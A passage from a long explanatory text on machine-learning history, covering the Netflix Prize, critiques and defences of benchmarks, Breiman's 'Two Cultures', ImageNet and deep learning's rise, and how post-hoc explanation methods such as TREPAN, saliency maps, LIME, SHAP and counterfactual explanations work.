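Here $\hat{r}_i$ is the predicted rating, from one to five stars, and $r_i$ is the actual rating. Because the errors are squared, one error of two stars counts as much as four errors of one star. Cinematch's error was about 0.95 stars, so a winner had to reduce it to about 0.86.

More than 50,000 people from 186 countries took part. A public leaderboard showed their scores on one part of the hidden data, and Netflix kept their scores on another part private so that nobody could tune a model to it. On June 26, 2009, a team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos passed the 10% target. The rules then gave its rivals 30 days to respond. One of them matched its final score to four decimal places but submitted its entry 20 minutes later, so BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won the million-dollar prize.

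The winning entry used a neural network to combine 104 algorithms. Orr and Kang report that Netflix never put it into service. Netflix engineers Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico explained in 2012 that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the work needed to get it running on the live site. The business had also changed since Netflix launched streaming in 2007, and the company learned more from what people watched, paused and abandoned than from their star ratings.

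Netflix did use the best two algorithms from a blend of 107 that had won an earlier version of the winning team an interim prize in 2007. One was matrix factorisation, which gives every customer and every film a short list of numbers and multiplies them together to predict a rating. The other was a simple kind of neural network. Amatriain and Basilico put the error of the two together at 0.88, compared with about 0.87 for all 107. That difference of about 0.01 mattered a great deal on the leaderboard but very little to Netflix, which wanted a model that was easy to run and maintain. Its choice doesn't show that it also wanted a model it could interpret, since the numbers in a matrix factorisation have no labels. The contest had scored neither quality.

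### What a single score leaves out

Early machine-learning papers often included a learning curve, a graph of a model's accuracy against the number of training examples. Suppose a decision tree's accuracy rises from 80% after 100 examples to 85% after 10,000, while a network's rises from 60% to 90%. The curves cross, and a hospital with 300 patient records can see that the tree would probably work better for it. A table of results after 10,000 examples shows only that the network is more accurate. Koch and Peterson found that such tables, with the best score in bold, had largely replaced learning curves.

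They base their account on interviews with 45 people from universities, companies and government, along with archives and a computer analysis of 90,000 papers. They argue that in the 1990s accuracy was the most important measure but not the only one. Pat Langley, the first editor of the field's first journal, asked for theoretical and psychological evaluation as well as experiments. Among the main mathematical theories of learning, one connected accuracy with the amount of data and computing time a method needed, and another connected it with simplicity. Several kinds of model were about equally accurate, so researchers could choose between them on other grounds.

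After AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, grounds for judging a model other than its benchmark accuracy counted for less. Koch and Peterson say the safest way to publish was to improve slightly on the current best network. They call the result a monoculture, like a farm that grows a single crop and does very well until it needs something else. A later version of their paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, puts more weight on a feedback loop. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, and large networks excelled at it. Because these networks were opaque, reviewers found them harder to judge in any other way and relied on benchmarks even more.

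Some researchers were content to trade understanding for accuracy. When Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy while accepting a prize for older work at NeurIPS in 2017, Yann LeCun, who had helped develop neural networks for images, replied that giving up methods that work because nobody understands them yet is like looking for lost car keys under the street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. But Church and Hestness, who had campaigned for more evaluation, worried that publication now depended on little besides numbers, and that insight was no longer required and perhaps no longer even wanted.

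For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, another leading conference, published in 2008–09 and 2018–19. They noted, sentence by sentence, every value that researchers used to justify or assess their own work. Of the 59 values they identified, performance was the most common and appeared in 96% of the papers. Only 15% connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harms. These figures reflect what researchers thought would persuade a reviewer, which may differ from what they cared about. They also can't show that benchmarks caused the emphasis on performance.

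### Breiman's case for predicting first

Leo Breiman's essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, published in 2001 with replies from other statisticians, made the best-known argument for judging models by their predictions. Breiman had made his name with readable models, helping to create CART, and had later developed random forests.

Breiman thought that 98% of statisticians belonged to a culture that assumes a simple process produced the data, such as a weighted sum of the features plus random noise. They estimate the weights and draw conclusions from them, for instance that a certain drug lowers blood pressure. People in the other culture treat the process as unknown and look for any function that predicts well on new cases. Breiman had come to this view while consulting on problems such as forecasting ozone levels in Los Angeles a day ahead. He objected that the first culture's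 conclusions are about its model. Those conclusions may be wrong if the model imitates nature poorly, and statisticians rarely tested their models on new data to check.

He called one of his supporting points the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime. Suppose that a statistician has 30 features and wants the best linear model that uses five of them. The number of possible choices is

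$$\binom{30}{5} = 142{,}506$$

and there are usually many whose error is within 1% of the lowest. One might suggest that income and age matter, another that education and region do. A statistician who publishes only the winner is presenting one witness's story as the facts. The instability of decision trees is another example, since the different trees that CART builds from slightly different data may predict about equally well.

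Breiman's other point, which he named after Occam's razor, was that simplicity and accuracy conflict. He gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. On a set of printed letters, a forest had an error rate of 3.4% and a single tree 12.4%. But on medical records used to predict diabetes, the rates were nearly equal, at 24.2% and 25.3%. The letters were closer to raw images, while the diabetes records were tabular data, so his results support the rule much better for some kinds of data than for others. The single trees were also built greedily, and a better tree might have narrowed the gap.

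Breiman wanted people to find the most accurate model first and then use it to understand the data. One of his examples was a set of records on 155 hepatitis patients, about a fifth of whom had died. Logistic regression misclassified 17.4% of the patients and a random forest 12.3%. To find out which of the 19 features the forest relied on, he shuffled the values of each feature in turn among the patients and measured how much worse the predictions became. The important features differed from those in the regression, and Breiman trusted the forest more because it predicted better. His method was a post-hoc explanation, years before the term was in common use, and his reasoning is still the main argument for explaining black boxes.

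In one reply, the British statistician David Cox agreed that prediction was sometimes the goal but thought Breiman had caricatured mainstream statistics. Cox preferred to begin with a question instead of a dataset. Often the question is what would happen under conditions the data don't cover, such as how many cancers doctors would prevent by using fewer X-rays. Testing a model on more data of the same kind can't answer such a question. For example, a forest trained on the pneumonia records would probably have predicted held-out deaths well, and shuffling the asthma column might have revealed that the forest relied on it. But shuffling would not have revealed that the forest linked asthma to a lower risk of death, because it measures only how much a feature matters, not in which direction.

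Bradley Efron, a statistician at Stanford, wrote that the essay looked, at both first and second glance, like an argument for black boxes and against scientific insight. He granted that the post office needs only a program that reads addresses correctly, but doctors who study hepatitis also want to know what causes the deaths. He also warned that new methods always look better than old ones and that complicated methods are harder to criticise than simple ones.

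Breiman answered that accurate prediction helps us understand, since a model that predicts badly has probably missed something about the disease. This is a good reason to distrust an inaccurate model but a weaker reason to trust the explanation of an accurate one, because by his own Rashomon argument another forest or network might predict just as well using different features. Later critics also argued from the Rashomon effect, as Breiman had not, that if many models predict equally well, one of them may be readable.

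### Hardt's defence of benchmarks

Writing for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts nearly all the criticisms of benchmarks, including narrow goals, gaming, biased data and an advantage for large companies. He is puzzled that benchmarks worked anyway. According to statistical theory, test data should be locked away, because people who keep checking their scores will gradually fit their models to it. Researchers instead put the test data on the internet and competed over it for years.

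Hardt answers that the rankings were reliable even though the scores were not. A model's accuracy on one set of photographs is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even a similar one, but a model that beats its rivals on ImageNet usually beats them on other datasets too. To test this, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web material that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. They trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

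This is strong evidence that benchmarks identified better ways of building image classifiers. But the experiment showed only that accuracy rankings carried over to other accuracy rankings, and did not test whether people could understand the winning models or safely repair them. Hardt also thinks language models have weakened this defence of benchmarks. Nobody can be sure what data these models were trained on, so a worse model may win because its training happened to prepare it for the test. Many current benchmarks combine dozens of tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models can change which strong model ranks first.

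### Did benchmarks create the preference for accuracy?

The sponsors' goals are enough to explain how the early contests were scored. DARPA wanted machines that transcribed speech correctly. The charity in the KDD Cup wanted to raise money, and few donors would have asked why they had received a letter. Breiman's clients wanted forecasts, and he preferred accurate models to interpretable ones even without a contest.

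The timing is also evidence that benchmarks alone did not cause the shift to black boxes. In Koch and Peterson's own history, decision trees were in fashion in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when contests were already spreading, and several other kinds of model took turns after that. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that neural networks lost on the benchmarks of the late 1990s to support vector machines, a method that draws the widest possible boundary between two classes, and that many researchers abandoned neural networks as a result. Scoring by accuracy strongly favoured black boxes only once one kind of black box was well ahead, which also required far more data and faster chips.

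Still, benchmarks did more than reflect what sponsors wanted. Netflix received 104 algorithms when it could use two, and no sponsor asked journals to drop learning curves. Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmarks organise research as well as measure it, because a new idea must immediately compete with methods that others have spent years tuning for the same test. When the people who would use a model were directly involved, they sometimes chose a lower-ranked one. The pneumonia researchers set aside their most accurate networks in favour of logistic regression, which they could check. A researcher competing on the same data for a publication would have had little reason to do that.

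Benchmarks probably spread an existing preference for accuracy from tasks where little else mattered to tasks where other things mattered too. The evidence is mostly interviews and a few well-documented cases. The effect of benchmarks is hard to isolate because data, hardware and corporate funding were changing in the same years, and no comparable field went without benchmarks.

Benchmarks can score qualities other than accuracy. FICO's competition, for instance, also tested the entries' explanations on data scientists. But the organisers of such a test must find suitable people to evaluate every entry, whereas a computer can check the accuracy of a thousand entries overnight.

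## How deep learning overtook other kinds of model

The contest that persuaded most researchers to switch to deep networks grew out of an unusually large dataset. In 2007 Fei-Fei Li, then a new computer science professor at Princeton, began collecting photographs of every kind of object that people commonly see. Her group found candidates through image searches but needed people to check them. According to the Understanding AI newsletter article *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, the group calculated that Princeton students would need more than 18 years to check them all. The group instead hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and finished in about two years. The dataset, ImageNet, had 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories. Many people doubted that the learning programs of the time could make use of that much data.

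From 2010, a yearly contest used part of ImageNet. Teams trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled photographs from 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each test photograph. Its score, the top-5 error, was the share of test photographs for which all five guesses were wrong.

The winners in 2010 and 2011 used procedures written by experts to summarise each image as a long list of numbers, for example by recording the directions of the edges in each small patch. A fairly simple model, usually a support vector machine, then learned to label images from these lists.

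In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered the ImageNet contest with a deep network, now known as AlexNet, that learned its own features from the pixels. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports an error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed features. The 15.3% entry had also trained on extra ImageNet photographs, so the team's entry that used only the contest data is a fairer comparison. The organisers' report, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), gives its error as 16.4%. That entry averaged the predictions of five networks, but a single network still had an error of 18.2%.

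AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million adjustable weights. The team trained it for five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), chips that were designed for video games and do many simple calculations at once.

On ImageNet, deep networks replaced programs that were already hard to interpret. People had designed the features these programs used, and the final stage was often a linear model, but its weights applied to long lists of image statistics that mean little to a reader. None of the leading entries was a small tree or a rule list.

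Vision researchers still expected to understand the design of their systems. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that, at about the time of the contest, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun's group because a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Jitendra Malik, a vision researcher who shared the general scepticism, writes in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* that he told Hinton that Hinton would need results on the real-world datasets the field used, which AlexNet then supplied. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson, interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), thinks that without such benchmarks the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning.

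### Why pixels and words defeat feature-by-feature models

AlexNet's input was 150,528 numbers, the red, green and blue values of a 224 by 224 pixel grid. A column in a loan table means the same thing for every applicant, but none of these numbers has a stable meaning. The 5,000th might belong to a cat's ear in one photograph and to the sky in the next. If the photographer moves the camera slightly, nearly all the numbers change, though the cat is still there. A rule such as "if number 5,000 is above 120, predict cat" or an additive model's curve for that number would predict badly, and a reader would learn nothing about cats from either.

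A very small case shows what goes wrong. Take two neighbouring pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either dark (0) or bright (1), and suppose that all four combinations are equally common. There is an edge between them when they differ. As in the earlier example of the two drugs, neither input is any use alone, so the best additive model has two flat curves and predicts 50% every time. A network can solve the problem with two intermediate units:

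$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1), \qquad \text{edge} = h_1 + h_2$$

If the pixels match, both units are 0. If they differ, one unit is 1, so the sum is 1. Training can find these weights, so nobody has to program the network to subtract one pixel from the other.

A GA2M, the additive model that allows terms for pairs of inputs, could also handle this case. But AlexNet's input contains more than 11 billion possible pairs, and one pair can show an edge at only one spot, while recognising a cat depends on thousands of pixels together.

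AlexNet's first five layers were convolutional: each unit takes input from a small patch, and the same weights apply to patches all over the image, so the network does not have to learn to detect edges separately at every position. After training, the 96 sets of weights in the first layer detected stripes and edges at various angles, or patches of colour. Later layers combined these into more complicated features. Removing any one of the middle layers raised the error rate of the network's first guess by about two percentage points.

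AlexNet's last hidden layer represented each photograph as 4,096 numbers. Photographs of elephants in different poses had similar numbers, even though their pixels were very different. These numbers work like the columns of a table, but they have no names. Even a short decision tree trained on them would be hard to interpret, because it would test the size of something like feature 2,317.

Words are easier to model than pixels because a word means something by itself. A linear model that counts words such as "refund" and "broken" may sort customer emails quite well, and a person can read its weights. But a word's role depends on its neighbours. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* cites a classic pair of sentences, "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana." In the first, "flies" is a verb, and in the second it is part of the name of an insect. No single weight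 for "flies" can be right in both, and in longer texts the word that determines its role may be several sentences away.

### How the lead grew

The organisers' report and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) give the winning errors in later years:

| Year | Winner | Features | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | hand-designed | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | hand-designed | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | learned | 16.4% |
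| 2013 | Clarifai | learned | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | learned | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | learned | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | learned | 2.25% |

A trained person gets about 5% wrong on the same task. The 2013 contest drew 24 teams, more than the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks.

Malik, who attended the workshop where the team presented its 2012 result, remembers researchers arguing about whether other groups could repeat it and whether networks could do more than label whole photographs. In the 2013 contest for finding every object in a picture, the winner still relied on hand-designed features and used a network only to rescore its results. But Malik says that within a year or two, networks had produced the best results on another well-known test of finding objects, and the doubts had mostly gone.

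Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's (2012) contest slides listed "More data = good" among their model's features, and larger networks also scored better. This gave people a reason to collect more data and buy faster chips, which made still larger networks possible. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation was the path of least resistance, because it reliably brought some improvement, whereas a new idea might bring none.

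The Toronto team also published its GPU code, so other groups did not have to write their own. In 2013 LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded ICLR, a conference devoted to deep learning, as *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) recounts. Training a network took much trial and error, which students learned best in a laboratory that already did it. Technology companies wanted to hire those students, and Google bought the Toronto team's new company within months of the contest. Students who preferred rule lists probably had fewer job offers, and they also faced the lack of teaching and software that Rudin complained about.

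### Was it the hardware?

Luck may also have helped deep networks succeed. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Deep networks are her main example. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by 1989, but ordinary processors were badly suited to them. Training a network is mostly multiplying big grids of numbers, and an ordinary processor wastes much of its time moving those numbers to and from memory. A GPU can split the work into many small calculations and do them at the same time. In 2012 a Google project used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

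AlexNet's design supports this argument. It closely resembled the networks LeCun had built to read handwriting in the 1990s, one of which had about 60,000 weights. AlexNet had a thousand times as many, and no chip of the 1990s could have trained it in a reasonable time.

AlexNet needed more than faster chips. Krizhevsky and colleagues call Li's dataset "the essential missing ingredient", but even with 1.2 million photographs, AlexNet overfitted badly until the team added shifted and mirrored copies and randomly switched off half the units in two of its layers during training. The team also used $\max(0, x)$ units. In a test on smaller images, a network with these units reached the same training error six times faster than one with the older kind. They say they could not have experimented with such large networks without them.

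Other methods could use GPUs too. In 2011 a team led by the University of Amsterdam trained a support vector machine on one and won the contest for locating an object in a photograph, with an error of 42.5%. AlexNet's error on this task the next year was 34.2%. Koch and Peterson say that other kinds of model could not exploit GPUs or large datasets as fully as neural networks could. This could count as a strength of networks, since a method that keeps improving with more computation is useful when computation is getting cheaper. Hooker's argument is stronger on the timing, which depended on chips that the games industry had paid for.

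Hooker's argument explains much less about why readable models lost ground. No chip can give a pixel a stable meaning for a readable model to use. Ordinary computers can also train small trees and additive models on a few thousand patient records, so a lack of special hardware can hardly have held those models back. Readable rules had even benefited from the tools of an earlier period. Until the mid-1990s, Hooker notes, AI students had to master LISP or Prolog, programming languages that handled logical rules well and neural networks awkwardly. She thinks this helped keep rule-based AI popular for so long.

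After 2012, hardware was as much a result of neural networks' success as a cause of it, because chip-makers deliberately favoured them. A new chip typically costs $30–80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so companies design for models that already have paying users. This put unusual designs at a disadvantage. Capsule networks, which were meant to cope better with rotated objects, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and on Google's specialised chips. They might have done better on hardware designed for them, but Hooker admits that such counterfactuals are hard to judge. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) adds that researchers can also influence hardware, by writing programs for new kinds of chip and so creating a market for them.

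### Counting the papers

To estimate how quickly the field changed, Koch and Peterson searched the titles, abstracts and topic labels of papers published at 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018 for keywords associated with five approaches. They then used a statistical model to estimate the rate of publication on each approach. The rate for neural networks surged from 2013, while the rates for the other approaches stayed roughly flat.

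People were still publishing about as many papers on approaches other than deep learning as before, but the field was growing, so those approaches' share of papers fell. Suppose a method accounts for 300 of 3,000 papers a year, or 10%. If the field grows to 12,000 papers and the method still accounts for 300, its share is 2.5%. Koch and Peterson's statement that the other approaches "effectively faded away" is true only of their share.

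The counts are good evidence that attention moved quickly to deep learning, but weaker evidence about what happened to interpretable models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review that draws on Koch and Peterson, lists the approaches that faded as support vector machines, boosting (the method behind LogitBoost) and two families based on probability. Most of these are hard to interpret in practice, which means that much of the shift was from other black boxes to deep learning.

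The choice of venues also affects the counts. Seven of the 14 specialise in images or language, where networks had the clearest advantage, but the list leaves out ICLR and so misses many papers on networks. Publication counts do not measure how widely a method is used, and Koch and Peterson point out that millions of data scientists and academics still work with the older methods. The surge began just after AlexNet's win, but the counts do not show how much of it was due to the contest and how much to cheaper computation, larger datasets or company hiring.

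*From inference to prediction* (2026), a newer count that covers other sciences, finds that since 2015, the number of papers using deep learning has grown faster than scientific output as a whole, while the number using linear and logistic regression has stagnated or grown more slowly than output in their fields. Logistic regression is still well established in medicine, where researchers often want to know how much each factor matters.

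### From image classifiers to language models

AlexNet needed a label for every photograph. In 2013 Google researchers showed that a network could learn useful relationships between words just by predicting words in ordinary text, which needs no labels, so the training data could be far larger than ImageNet. In 2017 another Google team introduced the transformer, a network that relates each word in a passage to all the others, so it can represent "flies" differently in "time flies" and "fruit flies". Developers began to train one very large transformer on general text and then adapt it to many tasks, and ChatGPT was built this way. A bank can still test a rule list against a network and choose between them, but someone who wanted a program that could answer questions, translate and summarise had no readable model to choose, so the practical question became how to understand the network.

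## How post-hoc explanation methods work

Researchers were trying to turn trained networks into readable rules by 1988, more than two decades before AlexNet. Most of the early methods needed a network with a special design or training procedure. Others treated each unit as an on-off switch and tended to produce far too many rules to read. In the mid-1990s Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, got round both problems with a program called TREPAN, which ignores the network's weights and uses only its answers. It takes a trained network and the data behind it, and produces a decision tree that imitates the network:

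1. Run the network on the training cases and replace the true outcomes with the network's answers.
2. Grow a tree from these answers, much as C4.5 would. Where few training cases reach a question, make up new cases that fit the earlier answers on that path and run the network on them too, so that at least 1,000 cases inform every choice.
3. Extend the tree next wherever this could most improve its agreement with the network. A branch that 50% of cases reach, and where the tree is wrong about the network 20% of the time, scores 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. It goes ahead of a branch that 10% reach with 40% wrong, which scores 0.04.
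4. Stop at 15 questions, or earlier if the network almost certainly gives a single answer within each remaining group.

TREPAN has an advantage over an ordinary tree learner because it can make up cases. One of its tests used records of 303 heart patients. Four successive yes-or-no questions split these into groups of about 19 on average. An ordinary learner would have to choose a fifth question from that little data, but TREPAN can generate as many imaginary patients as it needs and have the network label them.

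The network correctly classified 84.5% of new heart patients, compared with 81.8% for the TREPAN tree and 71.0% for a C4.5 tree. The TREPAN tree matched the network's answer for 94% of these patients, and agreement ranged from 86% to 96% in three other tests. TREPAN's trees were also small. To find protein-coding stretches of DNA, its tree used 10 questions and the C4.5 tree used 155, although TREPAN's questions could be more complicated, such as whether at least two of three conditions hold.

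Craven and Shavlik meant the tree to describe the network, but a hospital willing to lose about three points of accuracy could have discarded the network and used the tree for predictions instead.

A tree of 15 questions about individual pixels would be useless, so TREPAN didn't help much with networks like AlexNet. Most of the methods that became popular after 2012 explained one output at a time instead of describing the whole model.

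### Saliency maps

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes a method for explaining image classifiers. The user supplies a photograph and a class, such as "dog", and gets back a map of the photograph. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would most alter the network's dog score.

If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the weights would show which pixels mattered. A deep network is not linear, but for images very close to a given photograph $I_0$ it behaves almost as if it were:

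$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Here $S_c$ is the score for class $c$, and $w$ is its gradient, with one number for each input value. Backpropagation, the method used in training to find how each weight affects the error, can also find how each pixel affects the score. This takes a single backward pass and needs no extra labels. Each pixel of a colour photograph has three values and so three gradients, and the map shows the largest absolute value among them.

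The two-pixel edge detector described earlier is small enough to check by hand. When $x_1$ is bright and $x_2$ is dark, the output is $x_1 - x_2$. Slightly brightening $x_1$ raises the output, and brightening $x_2$ by the same amount lowers it equally, so the map colours both pixels the same. This correctly shows that both pixels matter, but not that the network subtracts one from the other. Rudin makes a similar complaint about full-sized networks, citing a photograph of a dog for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same.

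Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a gradient shows what would make the image more or less like a car, whereas most people want to know what makes it a car. If a tree hides part of the car, for instance, the map might highlight the tree. They also describe relevance propagation, a family of methods that start with the score and pass it back through the layers, dividing it among the units at each step until every pixel has a share.

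Saliency maps contained some information about where objects were. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet contest and had an error of 46.4%. The winner's error was 29.9%, but the Simonyan team's network was trained only on image labels, not on boxes. The team's entry the year before was trained on boxes and had an error of 50.0%.

### LIME

A saliency map requires access to a network's gradients, and a random forest has none. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, wanted a method that would work on any classifier, including kinds that nobody had invented yet. Their method, LIME, fits a surrogate as TREPAN does, but the surrogate only has to imitate the model near one case. For a model that sorts messages by topic, it works like this:

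1. Take one message and make several thousand copies, deleting different words at random from each.
2. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
4. Use the lasso to choose a few words, then fit a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from which of those words are present.

The user gets a short list of words, each with a positive or negative number. For a photograph, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words, and the explanation is a set of patches. The general objective is

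$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the black box, $g$ is a candidate explanation from a readable family $G$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit of ten words. The loss adds up the squared gaps between the two models' outputs on the altered copies:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

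Here $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ records which words or patches it still has, and $D$ is its distance from the original $x$. The user chooses $\sigma$, which sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. A copy at distance $\sigma$ has a weight of 0.37, and one twice as far away has 0.02. Rudin and colleagues' objective for interpretable models has the same form, but its loss compares the readable model's predictions with real outcomes instead of a black box's outputs.

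In one of the paper's examples, a support vector machine learned to distinguish messages in an online discussion group about atheism from those in one about Christianity. It classified 94% of held-out messages correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On ordinary websites about the two subjects, the model was right only 57% of the time. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored 89% on the held-out messages and 69% on the websites. Accuracy on the held-out messages would have ranked the two models in the wrong order, but most people who saw LIME's explanations picked the better one, even though they knew nothing about machine learning.

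The words in this example were easy to recognise as irrelevant, and LIME could show the problem because it depended on which words were present. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that greying out patches of an image could not explain a model that calls any sepia-toned photograph "retro", because the tone is in every patch. If the model is far from linear even near the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

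### SHAP and Shapley values

LIME's numbers depend on choices such as $\sigma$, and they need not add up to the model's output. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) removed much of the freedom in these choices by using a rule from game theory. Lloyd Shapley devised the rule in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among people who contribute more in some combinations than in others. Their method, SHAP, treats the features as the people and the prediction as the proceeds. The result is a feature attribution, a post-hoc explanation that gives each input a share of the credit for one prediction.

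Suppose a model outputs 10 when neither of two features is available, 30 with A alone, 20 with B alone and 60 with both. How much A adds depends on the order:

- If A comes first, it raises the output from 10 to 30, so it adds 20. B then adds 30.
- If B comes first, it raises the output from 10 to 20, so it adds 10. A then adds 40.

SHAP averages over the two orders, so A gets (20 + 40) / 2 = 30 and B gets (30 + 10) / 2 = 20. Together with the starting value of 10, these make 60. With $M$ features in a set $F$, the share of feature $i$ is

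$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M - |S| - 1)!}{M!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

The bracketed term is what feature $i$ adds to the features in $S$, and the fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

On their own, A adds 20 and B adds 10, which would bring the output to 40. The remaining 20 points come from the interaction and appear only when both features are present. SHAP gives 10 of them to each feature, and a reader who sees only the shares, 30 and 20, cannot tell that there was an interaction. A model with no interaction at all can produce the same explanation:

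| Model | Neither | A only | B only | Both | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With interaction | 10 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Without interaction | 10 | 40 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 20 |

The difference may matter to anyone who acts on the explanation, because removing A lowers the output from 60 to 20 in the model with the interaction but only to 30 in the other.

The shares can even mislead people about whether a feature raises or lowers the model's output. For a user study, Lundberg and Lee invented a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, SHAP gives each symptom a share of +1, which suggests that each raises the score. Yet curing either symptom would raise the score from 2 to 5. When Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide the credit themselves, the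 answers matched SHAP much better than they matched LIME. They counted this in SHAP's favour, but it is evidence only that people find the shares plausible, not that the shares tell them how the model behaves.

SHAP's main theoretical attraction is a proof that only its way of dividing credit among features has three properties: the shares add up to the output, an absent feature gets nothing, and a feature's share does not fall if the model changes to give it a larger effect. Three earlier methods had already used Shapley values, but Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and several methods for neural networks belonged to the same family and lacked some of these properties. However, the proof covers only explanations that assign one number to each feature and add them up, a form that hides interactions between features.

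*InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) shows that this happens in general. SHAP divides every interaction equally among the features involved, however many there are. The paper suggests training an additive model on the same data as a check. If the additive model is as accurate as the black box, SHAP's shares are generally trustworthy. But in that case the owner might as well use the additive model, whose curves show everything it does. In the paper's experiments on identifying birds in photographs, additive models were far less accurate than deep networks, so SHAP's shares might not be trustworthy where people most needed an explanation.

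*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes a later version of SHAP that reports a separate number for each pair of features, so it would show the 20 points. The explanation is longer, since 30 features form 435 pairs, and it still doesn't separate interactions among three or more features from the totals.

SHAP also needs a way to represent an absent feature, because most models need a value for every input. In principle, it averages the model's output over cases that share the known features. In practice, programs often fill the gaps with values from other cases, as though the features were independent. A loan model might then have to score a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The model never learned from combinations like this, so its output for them may be misleading, a problem Molnar and colleagues warn about in such methods generally.

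The other difficulty is that $M$ features have $2^M$ combinations, which is 1,024 for ten features and more than a billion for 30. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP samples some of the combinations and fits a weighted linear model, as LIME does, but with weights that make the result approach the Shapley values. In the example with A and B, LIME might weight the full case at 1, each case with one feature at 0.5 and the empty case at 0.25. It would then assign about 33 to A and 23 to B, and its total for the full case would be about 58 instead of 60. Kernel SHAP's weights make the total exactly 60 and assign 30 to A and 20 to B.

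### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation tells people what would have changed a decision, like the 80 months of account age in the earlier loan example. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed, partly with European data protection law in mind, that companies give such explanations for all automated decisions. To find one, a program searches for a new input $x'$ that gets the desired output $y'$ while staying as close as possible to the real input $x$:

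$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term penalises outputs that are far from the desired one, and the program increases $\lambda$ until the output is close enough. The second term measures how much the input has changed. The search works much like training, except that it adjusts the input instead of the model's weights.

The answer depends heavily on how the program measures distance. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing the change in each feature by a measure of how much that feature typically varies, then adding up the results:

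$$d(x, x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

$\text{MAD}_k$ is the median distance of feature $k$ from its own median. Suppose an applicant could get the loan either by earning £15,000 more or by staying in the same job for four more years. If the median distance is £10,000 for income and two years for time in a job, the first change counts as 1.5 and the second as 2, so the program would suggest the higher income. Like the lasso's penalty, this distance favours changing only a few features.

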